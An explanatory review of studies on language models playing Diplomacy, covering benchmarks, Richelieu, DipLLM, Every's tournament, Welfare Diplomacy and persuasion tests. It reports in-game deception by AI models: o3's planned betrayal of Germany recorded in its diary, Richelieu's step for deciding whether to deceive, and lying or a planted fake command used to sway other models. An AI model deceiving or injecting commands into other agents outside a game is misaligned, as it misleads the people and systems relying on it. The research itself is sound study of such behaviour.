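The prompt also mattered here. GPT-4o won in 16 years when the instructions led it through its reasoning step by step and made it list facts about the board. Without the reasoning steps, it had 17 centres after 20 years, and with neither aid it had 15, the number available without a fight. These also seem to be single games, but they suggest that GPT-4o's win depended partly on a prompt that reminded it how attacks work.

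### What happened when the models could talk

Yao and colleagues then had two to five models share the seven powers, and ran each arrangement once without negotiation and once with it. The table shows how many centres the tested model held at the end of each game, with the game without negotiation first.

| Models in the game | Powers run by the tested model | Centres at the start | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
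|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

The researchers conclude that models do worse as the number of players grows, but the tested model also controlled fewer powers in the larger games and so started with fewer centres. Without messages, o1 grew from 10 centres to 27 in the smallest game and from 3 to 15 in the largest, a greater proportional gain. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo collapsed in the five-model game, but they were also playing a different country against different opponents.

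In all four games with messages, o1 finished with fewer centres than it did without them, while GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each gained centres in three of the four. In the four-model game, o1-preview also fell, from 15 centres to 11, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16 and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0 to 5. Each result comes from only one game, so some of these changes are probably luck, but o1's losses are large and consistent.

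In the four-model game, o1's moves succeeded more often when it could exchange messages (85%) than when it could not (70%). This does not fit Yao and colleagues' view that heavy social interaction disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well. The share of o1's moves that were attacks on occupied provinces changed more, falling from 64 of 161 without messages to 12 of 75 with them.

o1 may simply have talked its way into peace while its rivals expanded. When Yao and colleagues used a model judge to label 1,864 messages from games between six models, o1 sent about nine messages promoting peace for every one provoking conflict. The ratio for GPT-4o was about three to one, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku provoked conflict slightly more often than they promoted peace. But this explanation doesn't fit every game. In the two-model game, attacks made up 19% of o1's moves both with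 and without messages, and it still lost 12 centres when negotiation was switched on.

By one measure, o1 was also the best negotiator. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's. Human annotators checked 5% of the messages and agreed with 95% of the judge's labels for acceptance. However, a proposal could count as accepted if the recipient did not object, so acceptance is weak evidence that the recipient acted on the proposal.

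The models could agree not to fight, but their negotiations seem to have produced very few of the joint attacks that make an alliance valuable in Diplomacy. In the games with messages, o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave 1,424 orders to support their own attacks and only 42 to support another player's, of which nine succeeded. Difficulty with the notation can't be the main reason, because SPIN-Bench lists every legal order, unlike the 2025 harness, where models have to work out the wording of such orders themselves.

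### How plain GPT-4 did against Cicero

The only result here for a plain chat model against Cicero comes from researchers who were building something more elaborate. Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, surrounded GPT-4 with software that guides it through each turn. The resulting system, also called Richelieu, works as follows:

1. It judges which powers are friends or enemies and what they intend.
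2. It sets a short-term goal, such as containing a power that is growing too strong, and revises it after looking up similar positions from earlier games.
3. During negotiations, it considers whether the other player is lying and whether it should deceive that player.
4. It chooses its orders.
5. It records what happened and later rates how well its goal worked out.

Richelieu builds its memory by playing all seven powers against itself. It needs no human games, and GPT-4's parameters don't change. Its only training for Diplomacy is the records of these practice games, which it can look up later.

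To find out which parts mattered, Guan and colleagues removed them all and added them back one at a time. In each test, three copies of the system played four copies of Cicero, apparently in games with messages.

| Version of the system | Won | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding judgements about other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Adding short-term goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
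| Adding the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding memory and reflection | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding experience from self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Plain GPT-4 was almost always defeated, which here means that it lost all its centres or another power won outright. Making it set short-term goals helped most, cutting defeats by 22 percentage points. Guan and colleagues had noticed that language models tend to pursue immediate gains and neglect later threats, which may explain why this helped so much. The negotiation steps helped less, which fits the evidence that Cicero owed its success mainly to strategy.

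GPT-4 did poorly, but this result does not show how the models in the 2025 benchmark would do. GPT-4 is older, and it played without the harness that Duffy and colleagues spent months improving. It may have lost some games because it misread the board.

### Systems built for Diplomacy

The complete Richelieu system played about as well as Cicero in games with messages. With three copies of Richelieu against four of Cicero, Richelieu won 6.7% of the time and Cicero 6.1%. With four copies of Richelieu against three of Cicero, the figures were 6.8% and 6.0%. Guan and colleagues say they typically played 1,000 rounds. If they did so here, chance could easily produce the gap in either test.

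The Richelieu paper also reports that its agent scored about 10% more than Cicero under C-Diplo, a scoring system from human tournaments. C-Diplo gives 93 points for an outright win and 54 for leading a drawn game with 16 centres. Under the Game Score, the same two results are only two points apart if the win comes in 1925, so the choice of scoring system can change which style of play looks best.

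Richelieu had a much larger advantage over AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program that also runs on a language model. In games that again allowed messages, Richelieu won 9.1% of the time and AutoGPT won 1.6%. Guan and colleagues also tested Richelieu without messages against Cicero and five programs designed for no-press play, and report that it outscored all of them.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, took a different approach and trained a language model on the game itself. Their system plays only no-press Diplomacy. It chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen:

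π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_D₋₁)

In this formula, s is the board position, a₁ is the first unit's order, D is the number of units and π is the probability of choosing an order. Three units with 26 possible orders each have 17,576 combinations. DipLLM instead makes three successive choices from 26 options each, and can fit later choices to earlier ones. For example, it can order a second army to support an attack it has already chosen for the first.

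The training data came from DipNet, an older program that learned from human games. Xu and colleagues had DipNet play, then used a search program to estimate the value of different orders. They trained the language model towards a policy in which the probability of a set of orders is proportional to

exp(β log τ + Q)

where Q is the expected value of the orders, τ is the probability that DipNet would choose them and β sets how much weight to give to DipNet's human-like habits. Cicero's planning engine strikes a similar balance between good moves and human ones. In DipLLM's case, the search takes place before training, and the language model learns to produce similar choices without running a search during the game.

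Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM outperforms Cicero in no-press play after training on 1.5% as much data. The percentage is estimated from computing power because the papers on Cicero and similar systems do not give exact amounts of data. Xu and colleagues first tested DipLLM against a group of programs, including Cicero, with search turned off, and then against Cicero with search turned on. Cicero could not send messages in any of these games, so the results do not measure negotiating ability.

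### Comparisons that are still missing

The studies differ so much in their rules and opponents that their scores can't be placed on one scale.

| System tested | Messages allowed | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models tested by Duffy and colleagues | Yes | Six copies of Devstral-Small |
| Chat models in the basic-skill test by Yao and colleagues | No | Six powers that never move |
| Chat models in the larger games by Yao and colleagues | With and without | Other chat models |
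| Plain GPT-4 tested by Guan and colleagues | Apparently yes | Cicero |
| Richelieu | With and without | Cicero in both; AutoGPT with messages; five other programs without |
| DipLLM | No | Cicero and other programs |

None of these studies tested o3, Kimi-K2 or any other model in the 2025 score table against Cicero, or had a chat model negotiate with human players. The one human result comes from a game in which the other six powers did not move their units and the players exchanged no messages. Richelieu and DipLLM did not face people in the tests described here, so their results against Cicero do not show that they can match its league record against humans.

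Playing Cicero is also a different test from playing people, because Cicero's engine predicts the moves of human players. A chat model might do unusually well or badly against it simply because the model behaves differently from a person. To learn whether chat models have reached human level, researchers would need to have them play many full-press games with people, rotate the countries, and compare their results with those of the humans in the same games.

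## What happened in the open tournaments, and how do models differ in style?

In June 2025, before they published any benchmark scores, Alex Duffy and his colleagues at Every launched AI Diplomacy, a public tournament in which a chat model played each power. They streamed the games live on Twitch. OpenAI's o3 became known as a schemer, Anthropic's Claude as a pacifist, and DeepSeek's R1 for making threats. These reputations rest on a fairly small number of games, which the organisers mostly describe without quoting. The team later measured some aspects of style more carefully, though largely in other models.

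### How the tournament began

The project began after Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Noam Brown, who had helped build Cicero, publicly discussed having language models compete at games. Samuel Paech, who worked with Duffy on the harness, had already made his own Diplomacy benchmark, DiploBench.

In the launch article on Every's *AI Diplomacy* page, Duffy argues that fixed tests were becoming less useful because models had improved so fast that they routinely got top marks, and because AI companies tune their models to whatever people measure. He wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. He also wanted a test that people outside the field, such as his barber, would care about.

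Every lists 18 models that took part, seven at a time:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, QwQ-32B |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 |
| Nous Research | DeepHermes 3 |

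Games took up to 36 hours, and some ran far beyond 1925, the year the later benchmark games stopped. A newsletter from Every (2025) describes a game in which o3 kept up a deception for more than 40 game years, or over 80 rounds of negotiation and orders. The harness carries old agreements forward mainly through a model's own notes, so a deception that long also requires good note-taking.

### Who won

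o3 won most often, but the organisers are vague about how many games they ran. Every's newsletter mentions "dozens of games", and its launch post on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, says Every tested the models in "countless games". The most specific account comes from an Indian news site. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which summarises Duffy's article, o3 was the overwhelming winner in 15 runs of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won on one occasion, and R1 came close more than once. Firstpost calls o3 "ChatGPT 3.0" throughout, which is a reason to be careful with its other details.

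The 15 games had 105 seats for 18 models, an average of fewer than six games each, so a typical model could not have played all seven countries. Results in Diplomacy depend heavily on which country a player has, as the all-Cicero games showed, and on the opponents. A clear lead over 15 games is reasonable evidence that o3 was strong, especially as it later had the highest average in the benchmark too, but 15 games are not enough to rank the models below it.

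### o3 as the schemer

Every's most detailed accounts are of o3. In one game, o3 played Italy and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. Every reports that o3 told different players different things for decades of game time, and that it assured Germany of its friendship while arranging Germany's downfall. According to Firstpost, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was prepared to "exploit German collapse".

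The newsletter also describes a game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany. o3 led a coalition to stop it but secretly protected Germany from elimination, then changed course and won. Every doesn't explain why o3 would protect a power it was fighting, but a sensible reason would be to stop its partners from picking up many of Germany's centres in a quick collapse. A weakened Germany would also keep those partners occupied and leave more for o3 to take later.

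In Firstpost's account, Claude began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and went on to win. Every's published rules for the tournament describe a win at 18 centres and do not mention draws, so Claude may have given up an ally for a result that was not possible in the game.

These stories could all come from a single game. In the first two, o3 works against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which plays Germany. In the third, o3 draws away one of Gemini's allies. If so, the best-known evidence for o3's scheming is one long, well-documented success, retold in several ways.

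The diary entry is still strong evidence about that game. When a player promises peace and then attacks, an observer who sees only the message and the order can't rule out that the player changed its mind. That explanation is much less plausible when the model wrote in its diary that it misled someone.

### Claude as the pacifist

The newsletter Every says that the Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, and that they could not give up their collaborative habits when survival required deception. In its Product Hunt post, Every says that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing".

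The story of the four-way draw partly fits this picture, since Claude preferred a shared result to a win. But Claude also joined a coalition against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been relying on Claude's help. Players would normally call that a betrayal, though Claude might have openly broken off the alliance first. Firstpost does not say which Claude model was playing, but if it was Opus 4, the claim that it "refused to betray anyone" is too strong.

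Another result suggests that peacefulness is not a weakness of the whole Claude family. In August 2025, the organisers at Every published results from 20-game tests in which various models played France against weaker opponents. o3 led overall, but a long-context version of Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the basic prompt. Sonnet 4 is a different model from Opus 4, and a model can beat weak opponents without deceiving them. Even so, a player that always put peace ahead of victory would be unlikely to come first in a test that rewards capturing centres.

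### DeepSeek R1 as the one that made threats

R1's reputation comes from a single sentence it sent at the start of a game, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy writes that the model had decided "unprompted" that aggression was the best course. Nobody had asked R1 for that specific threat, but if the tournament used a system prompt like the one in the later paper, R1 had been instructed to expand aggressively.

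Taken literally, the threat makes little sense at the start of a game, because no fleet begins in the Black Sea and only Russia and Turkey have one close enough to enter it in the first round. R1 was probably writing in the style of a warlord. Duffy describes it as leaning into role-play, and Every reports that its personality changed depending on which country it played.

R1's habit of changing its manner with the country it plays makes descriptions of its style harder to interpret, because an observer who saw it play mainly one or two powers would get a lopsided impression. Firstpost also compares R1's threats to those of China's "wolf warrior" diplomats. Its only evidence for the connection is that a Chinese company made the model.

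### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and QwQ-32B

The other models' styles are described in less detail. According to Firstpost, Gemini 2.5 Pro sought alliances and tried to outmanoeuvre its opponents with blitzkrieg-like attacks. The main published example is a game it nearly won as Germany. It came close enough to 18 centres that opponents formed a coalition to stop it, and it failed to detect that o3 was working against it.

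Firstpost reports that Duffy was surprised by how well Llama 4 Maverick made allies and planned effective betrayals, but the article gives no example of either. This description is a little at odds with a later measurement, in which Duffy and colleagues compared how each model rated its relationships with how the other side rated them. About 40% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave a better rating than it received, for example by counting a player as an ally when that player rated it only a friend. GPT-4o gave a worse rating than it received in over 40% of its relationships. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's models matched the other side's rating 60% to 70% of the time.

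A model that overestimates how friendly its relationships with other players are could still plan a good betrayal, but it would also be easy to betray. The tournament reports don't cover how vulnerable Llama was to betrayal.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and was eliminated early. Every says the model lost because it overthought. The length of the messages is documented, but that explanation is Every's guess.

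### How far to trust the portraits

In these stories, only R1's threat and o3's diary note are given in the models' own words. The claims about Claude's motives, Llama's skill and Gemini's strategy are the organisers' impressions from watching the games. Those impressions may well be accurate, since the organisers saw far more play than anyone else and could read the private diaries. But they were choosing highlights, which tend to be dramatic events such as a betrayal after 40 years of friendship, so readers can't tell from them how often each model behaved this way.

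The organisers also had a business interest in attracting attention. Every sells AI tools and trains companies to use AI, and Duffy headed AI training at its consulting arm. He and Tyler Marques later listed Good Start Labs as their affiliation on the harness paper, which the AAAI conference published in March 2026. OpenAI, Cohere and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, gave the researchers free credits to run models. Duffy and colleagues say these companies had no role in the study's design or in the decision to publish.

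This gives the organisers a reason to present the models as vivid characters and to suggest that the game is useful to customers, but no obvious reason to favour o3 over Claude. In its August article, Every uses the results to recommend GPT-5 for people with time to write a careful prompt and Claude Sonnet 4 for people in a hurry. Every says that this agrees with its informal reviews of the models, but the article doesn't test whether behaviour in Diplomacy predicts behaviour at work.

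Press coverage tended to describe the models' characters in even starker terms. The technology site Xataka On called Claude Opus 4 a self-destructive pacifist and o3 Machiavellian. It was more sceptical than most, though, describing the tournament as a "technological Rorschach test" that exposed both the models' training biases and the observers' projections. Details also changed in the retelling. Every's newsletter reported that o3 deceived its rivals for more than 40 game years, but Xataka On wrote more than 40 turns, which is about half as long.

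### Hostile language over time

In the later paper, Duffy and colleagues tried to measure style by giving an aggression score to every negotiation message that four models (Qwen3, Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small) sent over 20 games each. They scored the messages with a small, ready-made program that recognises emotions in text.

All four models began with fairly low scores. Qwen3 became more hostile as the game went on. Kimi-K2 started higher than the others and levelled off in the middle of the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed below 0.2 throughout.

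Hostile language was not associated with better results. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same average Game Score, although Kimi-K2's messages were much more aggressive. Mistral-Small was about as mild as Gemini and scored far lower. Duffy and colleagues also conclude that none of these styles worked better than the others.

For three of the models, messages were more hostile when the average relationship between the powers was worse, with correlations of roughly −0.75 to −0.93. Mistral-Small was the exception because neither its language nor its relationships changed much. The strong correlations don't show that one causes the other, because relationships generally get worse and hostility rises as a game goes on, and any two things that change steadily over time will correlate strongly.

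A more basic limit is that the method measures the tone of a message, which can be very different from what the sender plans to do. o3's assurances to Germany would have scored as friendly. A blunt warning such as "leave Tyrolia or I will attack" would score as hostile even if it were honest. The emotion program also wasn't built for Diplomacy, so ordinary discussion of attacks may have raised some scores.

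The organisers' stories from the tournament don't include any of these four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a smaller model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its mild manner is weak evidence of how Pro negotiates. The measurements also don't show whether R1 really threatened people more than other models did.

### Ratings of rivals

The harness's relationship ratings, which run from enemy to ally, cover more models. Duffy and colleagues compared these ratings with the number of centres a model held and found the same pattern in every model except Claude Opus 4. As a model gained centres, its ratings of the other powers fell until it rated most of them as enemies, while their ratings of it stayed closer to neutral.

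Every describes the other models as becoming "drunk with power", and says that Claude "softened with strength". A simpler reading is that once the empty centres are gone, a model can only reach the 18 it needs to win by taking centres from other players, including those it has been friendly with. Calling those players enemies may just be an accurate description of the plan. Low ratings may also persist because the model sees its earlier ratings each time it writes.

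On that reading, Claude Opus 4 is more interesting than the models that followed the pattern. It had the same goal and must also have needed other players' centres to win, yet its ratings did not fall as it gained centres. This agrees with what the organisers said about it after the tournament, and it comes from the model's own records rather than a spectator's impression. It is the best evidence that any of the portraits describes a real difference between models.

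The result does not show whether Claude lost games because of its friendliness. Opus 4 has no score in the benchmark table, so its results can't be compared with those of models that turned on their neighbours. The result also doesn't show what Claude did to the players it rated as friends, since a model can attack a power it still calls an ally.

### Was o3 held back by its friends?

The other powers' ratings give a different view of o3. In the benchmark, Duffy and colleagues looked at these ratings for each tested model and allowed for the size of its forces, because larger powers tend to be less popular. o3 kept good relationships even when it had a large army. Kimi-K2, which won almost as many points, was much less liked.

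A successful deceiver would also be well liked, at least until it attacked. But the researchers suggested that good relationships might have slowed o3 down by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. To explore this, they had both models play the same benchmark games without messages. In those games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. With messages, o3 had led by 0.65 points, which could easily be luck.

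Reluctance to attack would be surprising in a model known for betraying its allies, and the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. It is unclear whether o3's lead really grew when messages were removed. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a change of this size, about 2.5 points, would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Even if the change is real, the reason might be that Kimi-K2 gained more from negotiating than o3 did, for instance by frightening weaker neighbours into giving way.

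o3 could also have behaved differently in the two settings. In the tournament it faced strong models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 formed its coalition. In the benchmark it faced six copies of Devstral-Small, which it could usually outgrow without any elaborate deception.

### Kimi-K2 with a weak neighbour and a strong one

Duffy and colleagues believe that Kimi-K2, at least, changed its style to suit its opponent. They support this with two case studies, each from a single game.

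In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In the fall of 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia to Trieste and from Venice to Rome because both were supposedly threatening Munich, although an army in Venice can't reach Munich in one move. France offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps if Italy complied, and threatened "war with a French boot on your throat" if it didn't.

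In return for Italy's obedience, France had offered to move an army to Tuscany. This was worse than it sounded, because Tuscany is an Italian province next to both Rome and Venice, so the move would take the army further into Italy. Italy did everything France asked, but Kimi-K2 invaded in the spring of 1908, three movement rounds after the demand. It wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany could threaten Italy, and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion.

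In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played neighbouring Russia. In the fall of 1903, Russia was preparing to retake Sevastopol, but Turkey still had a defensible position around Constantinople and Ankara. o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, even though Constantinople is one of only three places where Turkey can build new units. On the next turn, Russia took Constantinople and moved against Ankara. Kimi-K2 kept asking for cooperation as it lost its remaining supply centres, the last of them by the fall of 1905.

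In the final messages, o3, writing as the Tsar, told Turkey to disband its fleet in Syria in return for "an honourable exit" and a promise not to pester it in future games. Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, accepted and passed on information about Italy's plans. The two models were negotiating over an order that did not exist, because the messages come from a movement round, when a unit can't disband itself. A power without any centres would have to remove its fleet that winter anyway.

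Duffy and colleagues describe Kimi-K2's response as gracious acceptance followed by cooperation with its conqueror. Most of the exchange fits this description, but the Sultan's parting words were less gracious: "Turkey dies, but the monster you have unleashed will turn on its creators."

The researchers conclude from the contrast between the games that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents in some way, though they say the mechanism is unclear. A more ordinary explanation is that Kimi-K2 was responding to its position on the board. France was already the dominant power in its part of the board when it threatened Italy, while Turkey was under attack from a larger neighbour. Many human players also make demands when they are winning and concessions when they are losing. The harness refers to the other players by country, so Kimi-K2 would have had to work out from messages and moves alone that o3 was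 a stronger player than Devstral-Small.

A fair test would put Kimi-K2 in the same position with the same forces and change only the model playing its neighbour. Critical State Analysis could do this with little compute by replaying the fall of 1903 many times, with o3 as Russia in half the replays and Devstral-Small in the other half.

### Styles that change with the prompt

A model's instructions can also change its style. An aggressive prompt made GPT-5 a strong player, but someone who had watched it only with the basic prompt might have counted it among the pacifists. Mistral-Small held its units less often as the prompt became more forceful, and Every says that the other models reacted similarly.

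Even Claude Sonnet 4, which was already strong with the basic prompt, may have responded to the aggressive one. A commenter on the article pointed out that, in Every's chart, Sonnet 4's average and best scores both seemed higher with the aggressive prompt, though its results also varied much more.

In August 2025, Every announced Battle of the Bots, a tournament planned for that September with a $1,000 prize. Entrants would write instructions for a model, which would play against other entrants' models. A contest like this tests the person writing the prompt at least as much as the model, and the winner could come from any model family that follows instructions well.

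Some traits may be harder to change than others. Nobody in these experiments reports trying to make Claude Opus 4 treacherous with a stronger prompt. Its friendliness might be a firm limit trained in by Anthropic, or it might disappear as easily as Mistral-Small's hold orders. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model's behaviour outside the game.

### Do the same styles appear in other games?

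Duffy and colleagues borrow the term "strategic fingerprints" for these differences between models. It comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate. Each does better in the short run by refusing, but both do better over time if they keep cooperating. Alloui-Cros also worked on the Diplomacy harness, so the two projects are not fully independent.

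Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini models were ruthless and exploited players who cooperated too readily. OpenAI's models cooperated often, even when others took advantage of them. Claude was the most forgiving and would cooperate again after being exploited.

Only Claude's reputation in Diplomacy clearly matches its style in the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's o3 stood out for deception in the Diplomacy tournament, whereas OpenAI's models were cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Flash as "diplomatic", although the Gemini family was ruthless in the prisoner's dilemma. The two studies did not use all the same models, and the prisoner's dilemma has no messages, map or third parties. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that each company's models have one strategic personality across games.

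The Diplomacy results all come from models released by August 2025, so they don't show whether later models from the same companies play in the same style.

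## Can chat models persuade other players and hold a coalition together?

Chat models can agree on peace, and a round of messages can sometimes make an enemy slightly friendlier. There is much less evidence that they can keep an alliance working for years, or defend it when one member turns on the others. An early study, from 2023, used a version of Diplomacy in which all seven players can do well at the same time.

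### A version of the game that rewards peace

In standard Diplomacy, one player's gain is always another's loss, so an alliance can only help its members at someone else's expense. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, made three changes to the rules:

- After each winter, a power receives Welfare Points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if someone holds 18 centres.
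- There is no winner. Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as it can.

A power may keep fewer units than its centres can support. With five centres, it earns nothing that year if it keeps five units and three points if it keeps two. But units also protect the centres, so a power becomes an easier target with every unit it disbands.

The best arrangement for the players as a group is to share out the 12 empty centres peacefully in the first year and then disband every unit. Six powers would hold five centres each and Italy would hold four. Over ten years, that would give Italy 40 points and each other power 50. A power that then built a few armies could take its neighbours' undefended centres.

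Mukobi and colleagues proved that a peace of this kind can be stable on a simplified board with six or more players. Each player takes one empty centre, all disband their units in an agreed year, and if anyone cheats, the others seize the cheat's centres. If they wait until the last winter to disband, nobody has time to attack the undefended centres, but the players earn points only once. Disbanding earlier earns everyone more points but gives a cheat time to rebuild and attack, so the others must be able to rebuild and strike back together. The arrangement fails if they disband exactly two years before the end, because a cheat can then capture enough centres before the others can retaliate.

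### How the models played

The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-base, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. GPT-4-base lacks the extra training that makes GPT-4 a chat model. Each model played five games in which it ran all seven powers. Games lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn.

The system prompt told the model that it was an expert Diplomacy player and explained the new rules. Each request then supplied:

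- summaries of earlier conversations and the full text of the current ones
- the orders from the last three turns
- the state of the board
- every power's centres, units and Welfare Points.

The model wrote private reasoning first, then the orders it intended to give, and finally its messages.

To score a whole table, Mukobi and colleagues used root Nash welfare:

W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

Here u₁ to u₇ are the seven players' average points per year. Because the formula multiplies the scores, W is lower when the same total is divided less equally. If all seven players average 3 points a year, W is 3. If six average 3.5 and the seventh gets nothing, the total is the same but W is 0. The ideal arrangement described above gives a W of about 4.8.

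GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2.0 also did better than a program that chose orders at random, but many other models did no better than that program, and Claude Instant came last. Llama 2 captured no extra centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding units and rebuilding them. The paper's summary says that state-of-the-art models reached high welfare, which is fair for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 but not for the whole group.

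The larger models tended to do better, though the prompt may have favoured GPT-4 because the researchers designed it using that model. Removing parts of the prompt sometimes raised Claude Instant's score, but never to the level of random play.

GPT-4 played much the same way in all five of its games. Its powers took empty centres, soon began to disband their units and did not rearm. They hardly bargained over territory. In one game, Austria and Turkey both planned to enter Bulgaria, and Austria gave way as soon as Turkey mentioned its own plan.

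Before the experiments, Mukobi and colleagues surveyed Diplomacy players who had not tried the new variant. The players thought it extremely unlikely that all seven powers would make an agreement early and stick to it. GPT-4 more or less did this, but it was playing all seven powers with the same instructions. The Cicero researchers had found that a program that cooperates well with copies of itself may do badly with other players.

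### One defector was enough

To see how the peace would hold up against an attack, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter, which worked in three stages:

1. It played exactly like the GPT-4 powers until the other players had ten or fewer units, or until three years had passed.
2. It then handed its orders to a program that had learned no-press Diplomacy through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and attacked.
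3. Once it held more than ten centres, or when two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disbanded its units and collected points.

A single exploiter could earn more than the same power would have by keeping the peace. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map but had to share it, so the measured advantage was smaller.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. Five countries each played one game as the single exploiter, and the researchers' measure uses the best of the five results, so one lucky game could inflate it. The models' messages and private reasoning are better evidence of what went wrong.

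In one game, Germany was the exploiter. By the spring of 1905 it had taken one of England's home centres and built three new units. England, which had no units left, wrote privately that it was "heartening" to see powers such as Germany keeping their non-aggression pacts. France told Germany that it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing, and that its only unit would stay in Marseilles. That winter, after Germany had taken a French home centre too, Austria noted the aggression but still disbanded its only unit.

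In another game, France and Russia were both exploiters. Germany noticed that they were behaving aggressively but ordered all its units to hold, trusting that its alliances would "provide enough support". It made no plans with those allies, and France moved into Munich. A year later, after Russia had captured every Turkish centre, Turkey wrote that it had "maximized" its points by disbanding all its units.

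Mukobi and colleagues chose these two games because the exploiters did especially well in them, so they show the problem at its worst. Even so, the failure is basic, because the powers GPT-4 played could agree to disarm but did not organise the joint response that would have kept cheaters from benefiting.

The attacker, however, was a specialised, trained program rather than a chat model. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well. The program easily exploited GPT-4's peace, but that peace might have survived an attempt by another chat model.

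### The same game in 2026

In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study how translation errors affect a long negotiation. They ran five games for each setting, with Google's gemma-4-31B playing all seven powers. Each game lasted four game years, with five rounds of messages per phase.

They first checked whether messages mattered, and found that welfare was higher when the powers could exchange real messages than when they played in silence or received random ones. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues had also found that welfare fell without messages and tended to rise with more rounds of messaging.

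In the all-Cicero games, by contrast, replacing real messages with random ones made almost no difference to the number of centres. Cicero had a planning engine to choose its moves, and it was playing for territory, which one power can gain only if another goes without. In Welfare Diplomacy, seven players who agree to disarm can all score more, so they have more to gain from talking.

Mohammed and colleagues then divided the powers by language. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic, and a separate model translated between the two groups. Welfare stayed fairly stable, but the number of failed orders and clashes between units varied more.

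Some mistakes seemed to matter more than others. Games in which the translator more often turned "disarmament" into "armament" tended to have more clashes (correlation 0.34). The translator made only 46 such mistakes across 75 games, and the researchers stress that the correlation doesn't show what caused the clashes.

The peace held despite a lot of bad translation. But the same model again played every power and no exploiter took part, so we can't tell from these games whether a 2026 model would defend itself against one any better than GPT-4 did.

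### Winning over an enemy in one round

Hostile players are harder to persuade than players in Welfare Diplomacy, who have a good reason to accept an offer of peace. In 2025, Duffy and colleagues used Critical State Analysis, their method of replaying one saved moment of a game, to test whether models could persuade hostile players. They created a position in spring 1920 in which the six other powers, all played by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey then had one negotiation phase to improve its standing.

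The researchers told Turkey which method to use and ran 20 trials of each. An attempt counted as a success if a listener stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the new rating was only "unfriendly".

Lying and apologizing sincerely both worked markedly better than appealing to reason, fairness or empathy, which had little success. Duffy and colleagues put lying's success rate at only 11%. If that is the share of listeners who changed their rating, lying won over fewer than one of Turkey's six enemies in an average trial. Planting a fake command in the messages shifted the ratings more than any of these methods.

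The researchers repeated the experiment with different models as the persuader. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved very little with ordinary arguments.

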